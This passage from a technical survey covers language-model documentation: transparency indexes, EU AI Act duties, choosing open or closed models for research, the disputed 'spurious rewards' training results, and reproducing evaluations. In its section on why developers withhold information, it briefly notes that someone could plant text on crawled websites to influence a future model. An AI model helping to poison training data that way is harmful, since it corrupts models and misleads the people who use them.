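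Of the 37 releases that give the amount of data, only five also give an adequate breakdown by language or subject. Fully open developers also leave gaps in this information. Anyone with enough computing power could run a language detector over the developers' data, but a developer can do it once and save everyone else the work.

### A checklist for post-training

Islam and Zaman left post-training out. The full Transparency Index covers parts of it, such as human and synthetic data, teacher models, and whether safeguards work. It doesn't go into many of the settings that someone would need to repeat the training, so this list adds them:

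| Item to document | What to state |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The exact checkpoint, which may itself be a chat model |
| Prompts | Sources, numbers, licences and filters |
| Human work | Who wrote or judged answers, their instructions, location and pay |
| Teacher models | Which version of which model wrote which answers |
| Format | Chat template, system instructions, and which tokens count towards the loss |
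| Settings | Learning rates, passes over the data, how the software averages the loss, β for DPO |
| Rewards | The checking code, the judge model and its instructions, the limit on answer length |
| Selection | How many versions the developer trained, how it chose one, and any averaging of parameters |
| Results | Scores after each stage, including safety and refusals of harmless requests |
| Safeguards | The risk each one addresses and its measured effect |

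Nobody seems to have counted how often each of these is missing. In the weights-only releases discussed so far, such as Llama 2-Chat and DeepSeek V4, the biggest gaps are in the prompts, human judgments and rewards. A small laboratory could fill in the settings and format rows in an afternoon, which would prevent many failed attempts to repeat a result.

### The 2025 Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items about their flagship models. Of these items, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 concern its use and effects after release. The team asked companies to submit reports, scored the reports, and let the companies respond. Six companies, including Alibaba and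 DeepSeek, did not prepare reports, so the team gathered public information about them, partly with AI agents, and checked what the agents found.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. In the 2025 edition, which is still the latest, IBM scored 95, the highest score so far, and xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest, 14.

Part of the 17-point fall in a year came from changes to the index, rather than from companies becoming more secretive. The team changed the items for the first time in 2025 and made several of them stricter. The list of companies also changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four newcomers scored 32 (DeepSeek), 26 (Alibaba), 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for nearly half of the fall.

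Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37, and stricter items probably don't fully explain those drops, because IBM and Writer improved under the same rules. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

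The five companies with open-weight flagship models scored higher as a group than the eight with closed ones in all three parts of the index. But IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30 and are in the bottom half of the table. The closed companies average about 35, so the open group would be behind without IBM and AI21.

Who a company sells to may affect its documentation more than whether it releases weights. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) got about five times as many points for documenting data, computing power and other resources as the rest did on average. One possible reason is that business customers have lawyers who ask where the data came from.

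Other indexes measure whether people can get the files, rather than how much the developer has explained. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse rate models on 14 features, including weights, data, code, papers and licences, and give partial credit. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. The two kinds of index can produce different rankings. IBM tops the Transparency Index, but a researcher who wants to retrain a model would do better with Olmo 3, because Ai2 published the model's training data.

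### Do newer models come with better documentation?

Islam and Zaman's scores make it possible to follow a family over time. The 27 open-weight releases average 5.19 out of 24 and the 14 fully open ones 16.07, with no overlap: the best open-weight score is 10 and the worst fully open score is 14. These are the scores of the ten families with more than one release:

| Family | Scores in order of release |
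|---|---|
| Llama (1, 2, 3.1) | 10, 6, 8 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma (1, 2, 3) | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen (1, 2, 2.5, 3) | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Phi | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| DeepSeek (first model to V4-Flash) | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo (1, 2, 3) | 15, 17, 17 |
| LLM360 K2 | 17, 15 |
| Marin | 16, 16 |

Between one release and the next, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. This is good evidence that documentation doesn't improve by itself as a model family matures, but weaker evidence of a general decline. If falls and rises were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would happen about a third of the time. Islam and Zaman also scored the documentation available in 2026, not at release, so older models had longer to accumulate it. DeepSeek's fall is harder to dismiss because it is steady and comes from a single company.

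An unchanged total can hide changes in what the developer disclosed, as with OLMo 2 and Olmo 3:

| Item | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler's name and opt-out | No | Yes |
| Share of each subject or type of site | No | Yes |
| Type and number of chips | No | Yes |
| Total computation | Yes | No |
| Who supplied the computing power | Yes | No |
| Models that this one derives from | Yes | No |
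| The other 18 items | 14 met | The same 14 met |
| **Total** | **17** | **17** |

Whether this is a good exchange depends on the reader. A website owner benefits from knowing the crawler's name. Someone studying energy use loses a figure but can roughly replace it, since pretraining the larger model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens). The last loss could matter more, because other models wrote or rewrote much of Olmo 3's midtraining data. Ai2 names many of those models, but the requirement is for a complete account.

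A developer's total score can also rise while it discloses less about some topics. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, Meta gained three points for describing how it processed the data and one for its hardware, but lost two, for user data and for the share of each language. Neither report is as detailed about data sources as the one for the first Llama, in which Meta listed seven sources with their shares, from Common Crawl at 67% to Stack Exchange at 2%. For Llama 3.1 it gave only broad categories: 50% general knowledge, 25% maths and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Researchers can therefore look up how much of the data came from Wikipedia only for the first model.

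### What the scores miss

Each item is scored all or nothing. Meta published a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for training Llama 3.1 but got no point because it didn't explain how it measured them. Anyone can still check the figure, because 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives the same result. Meta also reported how much its main benchmarks overlapped with the training data, and Ai2 published a decontamination tool. Because the overlap requirement covers every benchmark, both got zero, the same as developers that reported nothing.

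No developer met the item on outside access to data, which requires naming an outside party that has access. Fully open developers such as Ai2 lose a point for not naming one, even though anyone can download their data.

Developers can meet four other items, on user data and licensed data, simply by stating that they used none. Those four items account for about a third of the gap between the two groups. Islam and Zaman also used two more items, code and obtainable data, to help sort releases into the groups, so the difference between 5.19 and 16.07 is real but partly reflects that sorting.

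The biggest limitation is that these scores measure what developers wrote, not whether it is true. A company that falsely claimed to have removed all benchmark questions could score as well as one that had removed them. The coding could also contain errors. GPT-5.6 extracted the evidence and proposed scores, and both authors checked all of them. However, the second author worked from the first's records, so nobody knows how often two independent readers would agree.

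These lists are therefore more useful than the totals. Someone planning a study of multilingual behaviour should check the language item for each model they are considering and ignore whether the model scored 15 or 17 overall.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document general-purpose models that they offer in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market before then. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the duties and who is exempt:

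| Duty | Most models | Exempt open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
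| Risk assessment, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. The developer also can't charge for access. A licence like Meta's for Llama probably doesn't qualify, because it forbids some uses.

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes systemic risk, although the developer can contest this. The usual estimate for dense models shows where some familiar ones fall:

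| Model | Parameters × tokens × 6 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 2.7B | 8.5 × 10²² | Just below the general-purpose threshold |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.5 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk |

A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than twice as many tokens. The largest open-weight models therefore probably can't use the exemption, whatever their licence.

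People who fine-tune a model rarely take on these duties, because they count as a new model's provider only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Olmo 3 7B, that would mean training on about 2 trillion more tokens, far more than ordinary post-training uses. Even then, they need to document only their own changes.

Most of this documentation won't reach researchers. According to the law's text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers give the technical file to regulators, who must keep it confidential, and can protect trade secrets in what they give to business customers. Only the training summary has to be public. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for it, meant as a common minimum. Developers list their main public datasets, say whether they used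 licensed, user or synthetic data, and name the websites from which they took the most text. They don't have to give the exact mixture or list individual works, so nobody could rebuild a dataset from the summary.

The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open-source models are transparent because they are open. Anyone can examine their architecture and behaviour, but their training is much less transparent. A developer can qualify without releasing any data or training code, and such developers often disclose little voluntarily, scoring an average of 5.19 out of 24. Requiring training documentation for the exemption would fit the justification better, but it would create more work for the small groups the exemption is meant to help.

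### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

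Compliance with the one public duty is patchy. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. AIAL's later *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries found and 46 apparently missing. Both numbers grew as the lab searched further, so they don't show whether compliance is improving. The lab graded the summaries by its own method, and the Commission may be more lenient.

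Even small teams can write good summaries. In an early review of five, Apertus earned top marks throughout and Hugging Face's SmolLM passed, while Microsoft's Phi failed, according to Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency*. Some summaries counted as missing may just be hard to find. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) advise developers to follow the official template closely and link to the summary from the model's main page.

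### Why developers keep things back

**Competition.** OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Open-weight developers have a similar concern about competition. They have given away the finished model, but they still need the recipe to make a better one. Finding a good data mixture takes many expensive experiments, and rivals could copy a published mixture without running them.

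This is a good reason to keep a mixture or filter private, at least for a while. It doesn't justify leaving out a change log, the share of each language or the overlap with benchmarks, which would help a rival very little. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose because it isn't competing to have the strongest model. Market pressure is unlikely to make the leading developers disclose much more, since the download figures from Longpre and colleagues show that people readily adopt models with undisclosed data.

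A list of training sources gives authors evidence for a copyright lawsuit. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A company's lawyers will therefore advise it to say as little as possible. But authors can't enforce their rights, or even ask for payment, if they don't know who used their work. A developer that discloses voluntarily also takes a legal risk that competitors avoid by staying silent. Both points favour a legal duty to disclose that applies to every developer, like the European summary. In the meantime, developers can publish totals by language, subject and date, which don't identify individual books.

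**Misuse.** Someone who knows which websites a developer crawls could plant text there to influence the next model. Detailed safety reports could contain working instructions for an attack, and publishing the material removed from training data would make it easier to train back in. Only a few items carry these risks. A developer can publish its filtering rules, the amount it removed and the effect on test scores without publishing the removed text. Moonshot has done part of this for the hacking material it cut from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Weights are also far more useful to an attacker than a description of how the developer made them, so a company that releases the weights can't easily cite misuse as a reason to withhold the rest.

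Documentation also takes work. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and kept communicating with the team scored considerably higher, and concluded that scores mainly reflect how highly a company prioritizes transparency. Some omissions are probably due to neglect rather than a decision to withhold information. A developer can show which omissions are deliberate by marking each checklist item as disclosed, unknown or withheld, with a reason for anything withheld.

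## Choosing a model for a study

Whether gaps in a model's documentation matter depends on what researchers want to claim, so they should decide that before they choose a model. Researchers who claim that a training method improves mathematical reasoning may need to know whether the training data contained the test problems. They don't need to know what a model was trained on if they only want it to find a proof that software can check.

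### Three problems with closed models

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for this choice. It defines a closed model as a hosted system, such as ChatGPT in a browser, that takes in text and returns text through a process the provider doesn't disclose. It identifies three problems with using closed models in research.

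**Unknown versions.** Providers update and retire hosted models, and some products adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two researchers who ask the same question on the same day may be testing different systems. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users choose an exact version, keeps old versions available and gives assurances about both. Researchers who keep a copy of an open-weight model should still record where and when they downloaded it, because developers sometimes replace the files.

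A hosted chatbot may combine a language model with hidden instructions, web search, a calculator and filters. When it gets a sum right, the answer may have come from the calculator, and when it refuses a request, the refusal may have come from a filter. Comparing two chatbots therefore can't show which has the better language model, but anyone with a model's weights can run it without these other components.

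Most hosted services return only text, but many tests need the probabilities a model assigns to words. Suppose a test item says that Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something instead, and the researcher wants to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". If the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.00001, the workable answer is 200 times as probable, even if the model's top prediction is "clothes". With a closed model that returns only text, the researcher would have to ask it which answer makes more sense. That also tests how well the model answers questions, which gives an advantage to larger and more heavily tuned models.

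The framework then asks whether each kind of model is good enough for a given aim:

| Research aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Find a solution that people can check | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only with a fixed version | Enough |
| Compare models | Only with fixed versions, each run alone | Enough |
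| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internals | Not enough | Sometimes, but may need training data or code |

The fifth row overstates what open-weight models can be used to show. Michaelov and colleagues' own checklist is stricter, requiring that a claim about the effect of a design or training choice be backed by enough information, including about the training data, to rule out other causes.

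Michaelov and colleagues say that renting access to an open-weight model also solves the version problem, but this works only if the hosting company states which files it runs and at what precision. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In a well-known example of version drift, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

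Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) point out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. They repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out numbers with small factors that would give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered composite. In most cases, neither version did the divisions needed to check.

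A model that outputs "prime" 97.6% of the time, whatever the number, scores 97.6% on primes, 2.4% on composites and 50% on an equal mixture. A model that outputs "prime" 2.4% of the time also scores 50% on the mixture. The default guess had changed, but there was no evidence that ability had changed. The study's coding test had a similar flaw. It checked whether the output would run exactly as written, so the June version lost points for adding text around its code.

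Changes between versions are still a problem, because anyone who studied GPT-4's answers to this question in March would have found nearly the opposite in June. But the claim about ability failed because of the choice of numbers. Open weights wouldn't have fixed that, though they would have made the mistake easier to notice, since a researcher could have compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for both kinds of number.

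Narayanan and Kapoor could correct the earlier study because OpenAI still offered both versions and the original team had shared its data. The two versions of GPT-3.5 in that study are no longer available, so nobody can repeat that part.

### When a closed model is the right choice

When researchers study how a popular chatbot affects its users, or whether it gives harmful answers, its hidden instructions and filters are part of what they are studying, so an open-weight model running without them would be a poor substitute. One documented case of dangerous advice shows that the chatbot can give such advice, but not how often it does. These studies should limit their claims to the chatbot as it was on the test dates, and publish the full outputs because nobody may be able to produce them again.

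Closed models also suit questions about the limits of current AI, since the strongest models are closed. If a closed model solves a problem, then AI can solve it, whatever happens to that model later. A failure is much weaker evidence that AI can't solve the problem, because a different prompt might have worked or a filter might have blocked the answer. A closed model's score can also serve as a rough upper reference point for open models.

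High benchmark scores are a weaker reason to use a closed model as a research tool. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) advises researchers to start with small, open models and validate the results on their own task. For example, a sociologist who wants to sort 100,000 news articles by topic can label a few hundred by hand and measure how often a small open model agrees with those labels. If it agrees often enough, a stronger closed model adds little, and other researchers can rerun the analysis with the open one. If only the closed model is accurate enough, the hand-labelled sample is still good evidence that the model's labels are right, even if the provider later retires the model.

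### The random-reward puzzle

Open weights solve all three of Michaelov and colleagues' problems for many studies, but they weren't enough to explain a surprising result from 2025. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR, then replaced the reward for correct answers with worse ones, including a coin toss. The model started with a score of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and improved with every reward:

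| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. They did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models and sometimes made them worse. The OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

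Part of the gain comes from a low starting score. The team later found, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that the untrained model scored 19.4 points higher with a prompt unrelated to the problems than with Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. According to Stoltz and colleagues, the comparison covered seven papers, and the claimed improvements disappeared because the starting scores were far too low.

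A poor prompt can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain how rewards assigned by coin toss could teach the model to overcome it. Researchers proposed three explanations: the model had memorised the test, it was already good at the task, or the training algorithm favoured its existing habits. They had Qwen's weights but couldn't search its training data for the test problems, because Alibaba hadn't published that data.

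### Had Qwen memorised the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for leaked problems without the data. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and let it continue with the most probable token at each step. This table shows how often the model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
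| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question, which was about powers of 2, and solved it, whereas Llama generated a different question.

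This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised many of the problems. If it were only good at predicting how maths problems continue, it should have completed some of the newer ones too. But the test can't prove that a benchmark was absent from a model's training data, because the model may have trained on a problem without being able to reproduce its wording. The test also doesn't show that memorised answers caused the gain from random rewards.

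To test that, the team built a benchmark called RandomCalculation from newly generated arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so the model would almost never earn a reward that required an exact match. Instead, the correct reward for an answer a to a problem with solution b was

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the solution is 100 and the model answers 100.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.002, or about 0.8.

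With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on 5-step and 10-step problems and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The team concluded that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

That conclusion is too strong. Long decimal arithmetic differs from competition maths in more than its novelty, and Qwen may have learned fewer behaviours that help with it. The correct rewards also gave partial credit while the random ones were all or nothing, so reward accuracy was not the only difference between the two runs.

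### Was Qwen already good at the task?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that random rewards work when a model already has the skill, whether or not the test has leaked. They measure skill with pass@k. Their best evidence comes from two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark. Operation asks models to apply newly defined mathematical operations, and Cipher asks them to encode and decode messages. Neither Qwen nor Llama could complete any of the shortened Operation problems, yet both improved on Operation with random rewards:

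| Test | Model | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Operation | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Cipher | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | 3.6 | 20.4 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |

Qwen's gain of 26.4 points on Operation is hard to explain by memorisation. Llama gained only 8.8 points from random rewards, and it may just have learned to present its answers properly, since rewarding only their format raised its score by 8.4 points.

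In an exception to the pattern, Qwen gained 8.7 points from random rewards on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that it was initially very weak at. Prior skill seems to help, but pass@k doesn't fully predict when random rewards will work.

### Did the clipping rule favour old habits?

The effects of random rewards don't cancel out, even though the rewards are as likely to raise a token's probability as to lower it. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping is the reason.

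Clipping depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its earlier one, usually with limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Between these limits, updates that raise the token's probability and updates that lower it cancel out on average. Clipping removes the updates that would raise the probability when the ratio is above 1.2, and those that would lower it when the ratio is below 0.8, so on average it moves probabilities back towards their earlier values.

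But a token that was already very likely can't reach the upper limit. If its probability was 0.85, the limit is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which is higher than any probability can be. The downward pull therefore never applies to this token, while the upward pull still applies if its probability falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6. Over many updates, this difference favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

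Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers on MATH-500, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Forcing the model to begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python gave much of the benefit without training, raising the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

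Habits other than writing code are useful too. When the team withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding format stopped helping, but rewarding particular wrong answers still helped on MATH-500.

Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by turning it off in three ways. Over 650 steps, the runs without clipping didn't reproduce the gain or the increase in code. But further runs with other random seeds varied widely, and some improved by chance. In the first version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised version of February 2026, they give clipping as the explanation.

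Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate upper bounds on the effect of clipping and conclude that it is too weak to teach the model anything. In their account, clipping makes answers less varied, but this doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, which conflicts with the earlier results for Llama. Their experiments include distilled models, so some of the conflict may come from differences in the starting models.

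### What remains disputed

Some of the explanations are compatible, because training could amplify memorised answers or existing skills through clipping. *Reasoning or Memorization?* uses clipping to explain how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain on MATH-500 comes from memory and whether clipping is necessary.

Evidence from the model's internals supports a role for memorisation. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with spurious rewards and traced the retrieval of memorised answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They then built a detector for memorised problems and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever it flagged one. The detector flagged no problems in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. On 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had solved only after training, the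 intervention made 19 answers wrong again.

The other 109 answers stayed correct. Some may depend on memory stored elsewhere, since the team found the mechanism spread over several layers. But the result doesn't show that memory explains most of the gain. The team also counted problems as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes what the team wanted to show.

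*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examined what the prompt contributes by training an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, with and without an instruction to solve the maths problem. The results with and without the instruction differed sharply, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The paper proposes that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. It also compared checkpoints from two phases of OLMo 2's training and found that one changed more than the other when both trained on identical answers and rewards. Researchers can't make that comparison with a model family if only its final weights are available.

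Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards and consider the cause unsettled, because the experiments differ in their models, prompts and clipping. That seems right. There is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised MATH-500, but the Operation results suggest that memorisation isn't required. The role of clipping is the least certain, because the runs without it varied so much.

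### Testing the question with Olmo 3 RL-Zero

Olmo 3 RL-Zero is a better starting point for this question than Qwen because Ai2 published the 7B base model's training data and removed reinforcement learning prompts that overlapped with it. A researcher can check whether a test problem was in the training data instead of inferring it from what the model can reproduce.

They can also create a leak on purpose:

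1. Take a checkpoint from before midtraining and a set of problems that don't appear in the training data.
2. Add a random half of the problems, with their answers, to the midtraining data.
3. Train the resulting base model with random rewards on separate prompts.
4. Compare the gains on the two halves of the test.

Scores on the leaked half of the test problems should improve much more than scores on the other half if the gains come from memorised answers, and about as much if they come from general skill. Running the reinforcement learning with and without clipping, using several random seeds for each, would show whether clipping matters. Researchers can also add half of the test problems to Qwen's training, but they can't be sure that the other half was absent from its original data.

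Olmo 3's pretraining data may still contain test questions, so researchers should search it themselves. Ai2's version of the algorithm also has a higher upper clipping limit than the usual 1.2, so an experiment meant to explain the Qwen results should include the original setting. The experiment could show that a leak is enough to produce the effect in Olmo, but not that a leak caused it in Qwen.

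### A decision procedure

A researcher can choose a model in four steps:

1. **State the aim as a claim.** "This chatbot gave dangerous advice in May" is much easier to support than "chat models give dangerous advice".
2. **List the information needed.** Think of the most likely ways the claim could be wrong, and what would rule them out.
3. **Find the minimum openness.** Choose the lowest level of access that provides that information, then pick a suitable model at that level or above.
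4. **Add controls** for whatever the chosen model leaves uncertain.

The table applies these steps to some common claims:

| Claim | Information needed | Minimum openness | Useful controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some AI system can solve this problem | The answer and a way to check it | Hosted service | Check that the solution wasn't already online |
| This product gives harmful advice | Full outputs from the product | Hosted service | Several dates and accounts |
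| Model A does better than model B on this task | Fixed versions, and often probabilities | Open weights | Test questions newer than both models |
| This part of the network causes a behaviour | Activations, and the ability to change them | Open weights | Change a random part of the same size |
| This training method improves reasoning | Whether the test questions were in the training data | Fully open, for at least one model | Random and format rewards, a second model family |
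| This data source causes a behaviour | The data and the training code | Fully open | Retrain without the source, with several seeds |

A second model family is a useful control only if it differs from the first in the relevant way. Qwen models generated some of Olmo 3's midtraining data, so Olmo 3 is less independent of Qwen than Llama is. Researchers often skip this control. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Shao and colleagues tested two published training methods on Qwen and other families, and found that both worked consistently on Qwen but often failed on the others.

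Suppose a team finds that its new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 20 points. Rewarding answers at random raises the score by slightly more. The team should first find the best score the untrained model can reach with a good prompt. It should then train the same model with random rewards and with format rewards, and test every version on problems published after the model. If the new reward still performs best, the team should repeat the experiment on Olmo 3's base model, whose training data it can search for the test problems. A team that can't afford the second experiment can still publish the Qwen result, but should claim only that the reward works on Qwen.

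## Re-running a published evaluation

Anyone who wants to build on a published score should first try to reproduce it. Even with the same weights and questions, the new score often differs from the old one, sometimes by a fraction of a point and sometimes by thirty points. Checking the model revision, chat template, sampling settings and scoring code first saves time, because they are quick to compare and can have very large effects. Software versions, numerical precision, batch size and the hosting company are harder to determine.

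### The model revision

Hugging Face gives each version of a model's files an identifier, but software that loads a model by name alone fetches the newest version. A researcher should load the version that the original study used, if the study states it. For this purpose, a compressed copy or a retuned model with a similar name counts as a different model.

### The chat template and system message

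Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, gave six chat models 200 maths questions with and without the chat template, while trying to reproduce another team's work. Every model got fewer answers right with the template:

| Model | Right answers without template (of 200) | Right answers with template | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
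| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 2 | 78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 5 | 36 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 45 | 14 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | 73 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44 | 40 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68 | 67 | 1 |

The drops for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B could be due to chance, but the largest drops can't be. Those probably happened because the team stopped every answer after 50 tokens, not because templates make models worse at maths. A model that starts with an explanation runs out of tokens before it reaches the final answer, which it had to put in a box. With a different templated prompt, 91.2% of Qwen3-8B's outputs contained no box and the model scored 5.1%. When the team supplied the start of each answer, the score rose to 31.6%. Qwen3-32B scored highest, 51.4%, with a prompt that combined the template with a worked example.

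Chat templates can affect scores even when the model doesn't write anything, so a length limit can't explain the effect in those cases. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) compared the probabilities that models assign to four possible answers to a quiz question. On 3,300 English questions, the template raised Olmo 3.1 32B's accuracy from 45% to 54% and lowered Qwen3.5 27B's from 50% to 37%. Qwen was 5 points ahead without the template and 17 points behind with it, so a study that used only one format could have reported either model as better.

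In *Gaperon*, their paper on French-English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) ran each test in two formats and reported the higher score for every model and task. They did this to avoid penalising a model for a mismatch in format. But the higher of two noisy scores is too high on average, and anyone who re-runs the tests in only one format will tend to get lower scores.

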